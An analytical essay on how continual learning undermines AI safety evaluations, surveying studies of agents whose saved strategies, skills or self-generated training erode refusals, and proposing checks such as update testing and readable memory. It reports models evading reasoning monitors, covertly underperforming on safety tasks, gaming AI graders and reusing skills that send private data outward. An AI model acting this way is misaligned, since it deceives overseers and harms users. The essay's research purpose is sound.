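Developers and government institutes usually test a model before release and rely on the results until the next version. This works only if people use the same model that the testers saw, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

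CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators ask for it, so it passes their tests. After release, some users argue with its refusals, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate reason. If CodeBot's updates reward satisfying users, it gradually learns to give way when someone argues. The evaluators' report then no longer describes how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody has attacked the model. Repeating the tests would help, unless CodeBot also learns from them and gets better at passing without getting safer.

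Oxford AIGI noted in January that leading models did not yet learn this way, and thought it was still some way off. But conversations and saved notes already change how a system behaves. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cover all of these cases by writing the chance of an output $y$ to a request $x$ as

$$p(y \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where $z_{s,t}$ is everything the system carries with it at turn $t$ of session $s$, including the conversation so far, its notes and its weights. For a frozen system, $z$ never changes, so one test of $x$ holds for every user. Once $z$ changes, two customers who started with the same release can end up with systems that behave differently.

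Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time as well as how it starts. Evaluators would run it through long interactions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile, and pause its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and habits. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change.

Forecasting by simulation could fail in two ways. Small differences between systems may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as with the weather. If they doubled every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten weeks. Simulations could also miss rare histories that end badly. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no bad endings is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.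 Among a million users, a 1% rate would affect 10,000 people.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design systems that avoid these problems, for example by pausing or reversing the learning when the monitor's predictions become unreliable. So far this is mostly a plan, and the one working example they cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window.

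Oxford AIGI also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features of a network produced its refusals, they could check after every update that those features were still there. The tools to do this do not exist yet. Even if the features were intact, that would not be enough if an update had changed which requests the model classifies as harmful.

### Goals that move as an agent learns

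Developers can choose training data that encourages the behaviour they want, and they can make safety training the last stage before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that an agent that learns at work loses both protections. Its work becomes a further stage of training that rewards doing the job well. An agent might change in ways similar to how people change in some jobs. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others.

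How far it changes would depend on what the updates reward and how large they can get. The comparison with human jobs shows only that such changes are plausible, since many people sell things for years and stay honest.

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent's behaviour can change a great deal even if its goal stays the same, because new beliefs change what the goal requires. For example, an agent whose goal is to be helpful and honest to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. It would then have obligations to them that its developers never intended.

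New concepts are especially likely to have this effect. A doctor in 1850 and a doctor in 1890 might both have had the goal of not harming patients, but only the doctor in 1890 would have thought that unwashed hands could harm them. The new concept helped the later doctor pursue that goal. A developer who blocked every change in how an agent applies its goals would also stop the agent from acting on what it had learned. Herd accepts that it is hard to separate beliefs that shift an agent's goals from beliefs that are simply useful.

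The 2026 essay adds that an agent may reorganize its goals as it thinks about them. It uses researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for treating earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, as utilitarians do when they explain many moral intuitions by a single concern for welfare. Germ theory similarly gave infected wounds and contaminated wells a common explanation. Value systematization carries a similar risk of overreach, because the broader value also applies to cases nobody had in mind. It might lead an agent to be kind to animals or to do something most people would find monstrous.

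An agent with a memory can keep such conclusions, and agents that share a memory can pass them on. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that values which favour gaining long-term influence are the most likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to spread them.

### Whether repeated character training would help

One proposed remedy is to repeat the character training that models get before release, which teaches a model to behave according to a written description of its character. The essay imagines a little of this training every day before the agent goes back to work. A critic made much the same suggestion in the 2026 discussion of Byrnes's argument about continual learning, adding that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values.

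Byrnes replied that character training works only because of a pattern in human writing. People who write "I will be honest" are usually honest in what they write next. If they had all lied in the next sentence instead, training a model on those words would make it dishonest. Byrnes infers that the further a model's weights move from those it learned from human text, the less reason we have to expect character training to work.

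Developers could instead use a separate, fixed model as a judge. Byrnes thinks that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the agent to fool it, while weak training would eventually fail to correct the agent. The first worry has some support from ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", and that this may not be what the user wanted.

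A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose each day's work moves the agent a distance $d$ from its original character, and each night's training removes a fraction $k$ of the total distance $x$:

$$x_{n+1} = (1-k)(x_n + d)$$

The distance then levels off at $d(1-k)/k$. If $k$ is 10%, the agent ends up nine days' worth of drift from where it started and stays there. The critic's hope depends on $k$ staying roughly constant. Byrnes in effect expects $k$ to shrink as $x$ grows, and if the nightly correction has a cap smaller than $d$, the drift never stops. Researchers could test this by running an agent through several hundred rounds of work and character training and checking whether its behaviour settles. Byrnes also pointed out that he and the critic were arguing about a hypothetical system that could develop a whole new science, and he doubts anyone can build one from language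 models.

### Agents that changed their own memory, tools and weights

Experiments on simpler systems show that learning can weaken safety even when nothing in the lessons looks dangerous. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that repaired ordinary software for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context window. In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organize several calls to Qwen2.5-72B on coding problems. The table's last column gives the results after the researchers added a simple warning, such as an instruction to treat memories as references and not rules.

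| What changed | Result | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies | Completed harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Organization of calls | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Organization of calls | Completed harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The strategies came from good engineering work, so the agent probably hadn't learned anything malicious. It may just have treated a harmful request as another coding task. Repeating the test with equally long but unrelated text in the context window would show how much the content of the strategies mattered.

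The second result may have an even simpler explanation. The improved arrangement asked for three answers and combined them, tending to favour more detailed ones. If a real answer always takes precedence over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three answers are refusals. With a 36.3% refusal rate and independent answers, that happens $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Three answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking change could undo most refusals without giving the system any new goal.

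Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from success. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund request and got a high rating, after which it started offering refunds far too freely. The team also wrote 40 short cases in which memories of past success favoured a bad action. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the bad action in more than 60% of them, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the cases to elicit bad actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in real work.

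Their results on tools are harder to interpret. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. But models also write insecure code when they start from scratch, so learning may not be the main cause.

In Absolute Zero, a model sets its own programming problems and Python checks the answers. Shao and colleagues found that every version they tested became less safe after this training, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. This is the most worrying result for self-generated data, because an outside check on the answers evidently does not keep a model's other behaviour from getting worse. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute Zero training.

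*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry harmful behavior from one task into later ones. The agents did nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, saving useful procedures as "skills". The researchers then wiped everything except the skills and gave the agents three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to do harm in the new tasks. For example, an agent that had set up a tool to send private settings to an outside address might do it again for someone who only wanted a standard setup.

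A safeguard called SafeEvolve reduced this harm. One model reads each new skill and marks the unsafe parts, and a second step can delete or narrow those parts but can't add anything. The system also retires skills that later lead to harm. On one agent, harm in the new tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also became less useful because some of the deleted steps were needed for legitimate work. A gentler version kept nearly all of the usefulness and still cut harm by 16 percentage points. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so agents built on stronger models may behave differently.

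SafeEvolve dealt with a case that is easy in one respect, since any competent reader knows why sending private data to strangers is wrong. A skill that relied on a concept the checking model lacked would be much harder to judge.

Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. In a simulated stock-trading task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but they often strayed from it when they continued from the records of weaker agents that had done so. This is a risk for developers who want new models to inherit old models' notes.

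A model can also drift toward its original values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but seldom gave up security or privacy when told to protect them. The violations tended to increase as a session went on. This slightly supports Byrnes's critic, who expected existing values to shape what a system learns. It is less reassuring for anyone who needs the agent to follow instructions, because an attacker could get it to break them by inventing a security concern.

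### Text that readers can misunderstand

Plain-language notes and reasoning help with oversight only if the words mean what readers think they mean. Reinforcement learning can make this less likely, because it usually rewards the final answer and not the clarity of the steps. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, which had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but lowered performance slightly.

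Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in odd ways in its reasoning, and readers sometimes couldn't tell what they meant. This is harder to spot than a passage in a foreign language, because a reader may not notice that a familiar word has a new meaning.

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games contain a milder kind of private language. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note published by ARC Prize that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". ARC Prize could explain that it recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. People who know the game already have these concepts, so they only have to work out the abbreviations. If an agent wrote equally short notes about a concept that nobody else had, knowing what the abbreviations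 stood for would not help.

A model may also do some of its reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes people. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the range runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, because Astra gets nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks. Adding hypothetical benchmarks produced estimates as low as 28 minutes. We therefore know very little about how much work such a model can do without written reasoning.

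Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal, but the absence of any sign of a problem in it is weak evidence that there is none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about testing in general, cautioning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

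### Asking models to judge new ideas

If agents produce ideas faster than people can read them, people could ask other models to pick out the good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test had 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

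Other researchers' scores gave the same winner an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that winner 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in that second group despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, so skill at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to bring the same skill at judging proposals.

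The test is small, though. A model guessing on 92 pairs would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of ten models guessing independently would score about 58% on average. Fable 5's 60% could therefore be mostly luck. Its 69% on 74 pairs that answered different research questions is better evidence of some real ability.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, so the task was hard for people too.

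Even a perfect score would mean only that a model shared the experts' opinions. That agreement is useful in an assistant that sorts proposals for the experts, but less useful for spotting a new concept, which experts may at first reject.

Models do much better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them choose the experiments while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *TASTE*, by contrast, a model had to judge each proposal before anyone had tried it.

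People who rely on models as judges also need to know that the models are performing as well as they can. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that Astra underperformed on these tasks without disclosing it. A model from another developer could serve as a check, though models trained on much the same text may miss the same problems.

### Making agents define their terms

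Developers could let agents learn concepts that people have not invented, but require them to define each new term before using it in notes or training data. A definition could still work on models while being uninformative to people, as happened with Gemma's word "lack". A better requirement would be that a person who reads the definition can predict how the agent will apply the term to new cases.

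Checking the concepts that agents coin mainly takes people's time. If an expert needs an hour for each definition, checking an agent that coins 50 terms a week takes more than one full-time reader. The work is harder when definitions depend on earlier ones. A reader with a 95% chance of understanding each definition has only a 36% chance of understanding all twenty in a chain. Developers could save effort by checking only the terms that agents use often or in risky work, but they would have to repeat the checks because an agent might start using a term differently.

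### Testing each update

Developers could also let agents learn, but hold back each update until it passes the safety tests. A week's delay would be short compared with the seven or eight months that SDPO took to reach a released model through human-written text. The agent would no longer learn continuously, but most customers would probably not mind.

Such tests can miss slow changes. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful test requests and loses one percentage point with each weekly update. The random error in comparing two versions is also about one point, so no single weekly drop looks alarming, but after 20 weeks the model refuses only 75%. Comparing every version with both the original and the previous one would catch this. Oxford AIGI similarly proposes limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it goes further.

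The cost of testing depends on how many versions of the model there are. A company with one shared model has to test one update. If a million customers each had a personal version and a round of tests cost $100, testing them all once would cost $100 million. The company could test a sample instead, but it might miss the few versions that had gone wrong.

### Keeping memory in plain text

Mistakes are much easier to undo when an agent stores everything it learns in readable files and its weights stay fixed. Oxford AIGI notes that anyone can delete a harmful document, but there is no known way to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. SafeEvolve also depends on readable files, since it works by deleting lines from them.

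Restricting agents to plain text that people can read may make them less capable. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the set-up preserved what R&D World calls its "hidden reasoning state" than when it had only its own notes. This comparison probably overstates the effect of plain text, because the better set-up also kept much more information, and the amount may have mattered rather than whether people could read it.

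Readable files can also mislead. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a stored preference can get stronger or weaker as an agent summarizes its own summaries, so the developer should keep the original records. A correct note doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents cases of agents acting on an outdated fact even though the current one was in their context window. The 2026 essay on continual learning points out that files are easy to copy, so an agent that kept everything it learned in text could spread its personality without access to any weights.

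### Requiring an outside check

The strictest of these options lets agents learn from their own concepts only where something external, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can test the results. Agents do well in such areas. In August, Anthropic reported that agents had reduced ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models, and that their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests giving even untrusted agents this kind of work, because anyone can measure the result. People would still have to decide what was worth measuring.

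This rule would not be enough by itself. In Absolute Zero, Python checked every answer, as the rule requires, but the models still became less safe. A developer would have to test the model's behaviour after each round as well as the correctness of its work.

It would also exclude much of the work for which people most need new concepts, because results there often come slowly or fit more than one explanation. A compromise would let an agent use an unconfirmed concept to suggest experiments, but not act on it or train on it until the results were in. In 1850, an agent with the idea of a germ could then have proposed a trial in one hospital ward, but someone would have had to agree to run it, and most doctors would have seen no reason to.
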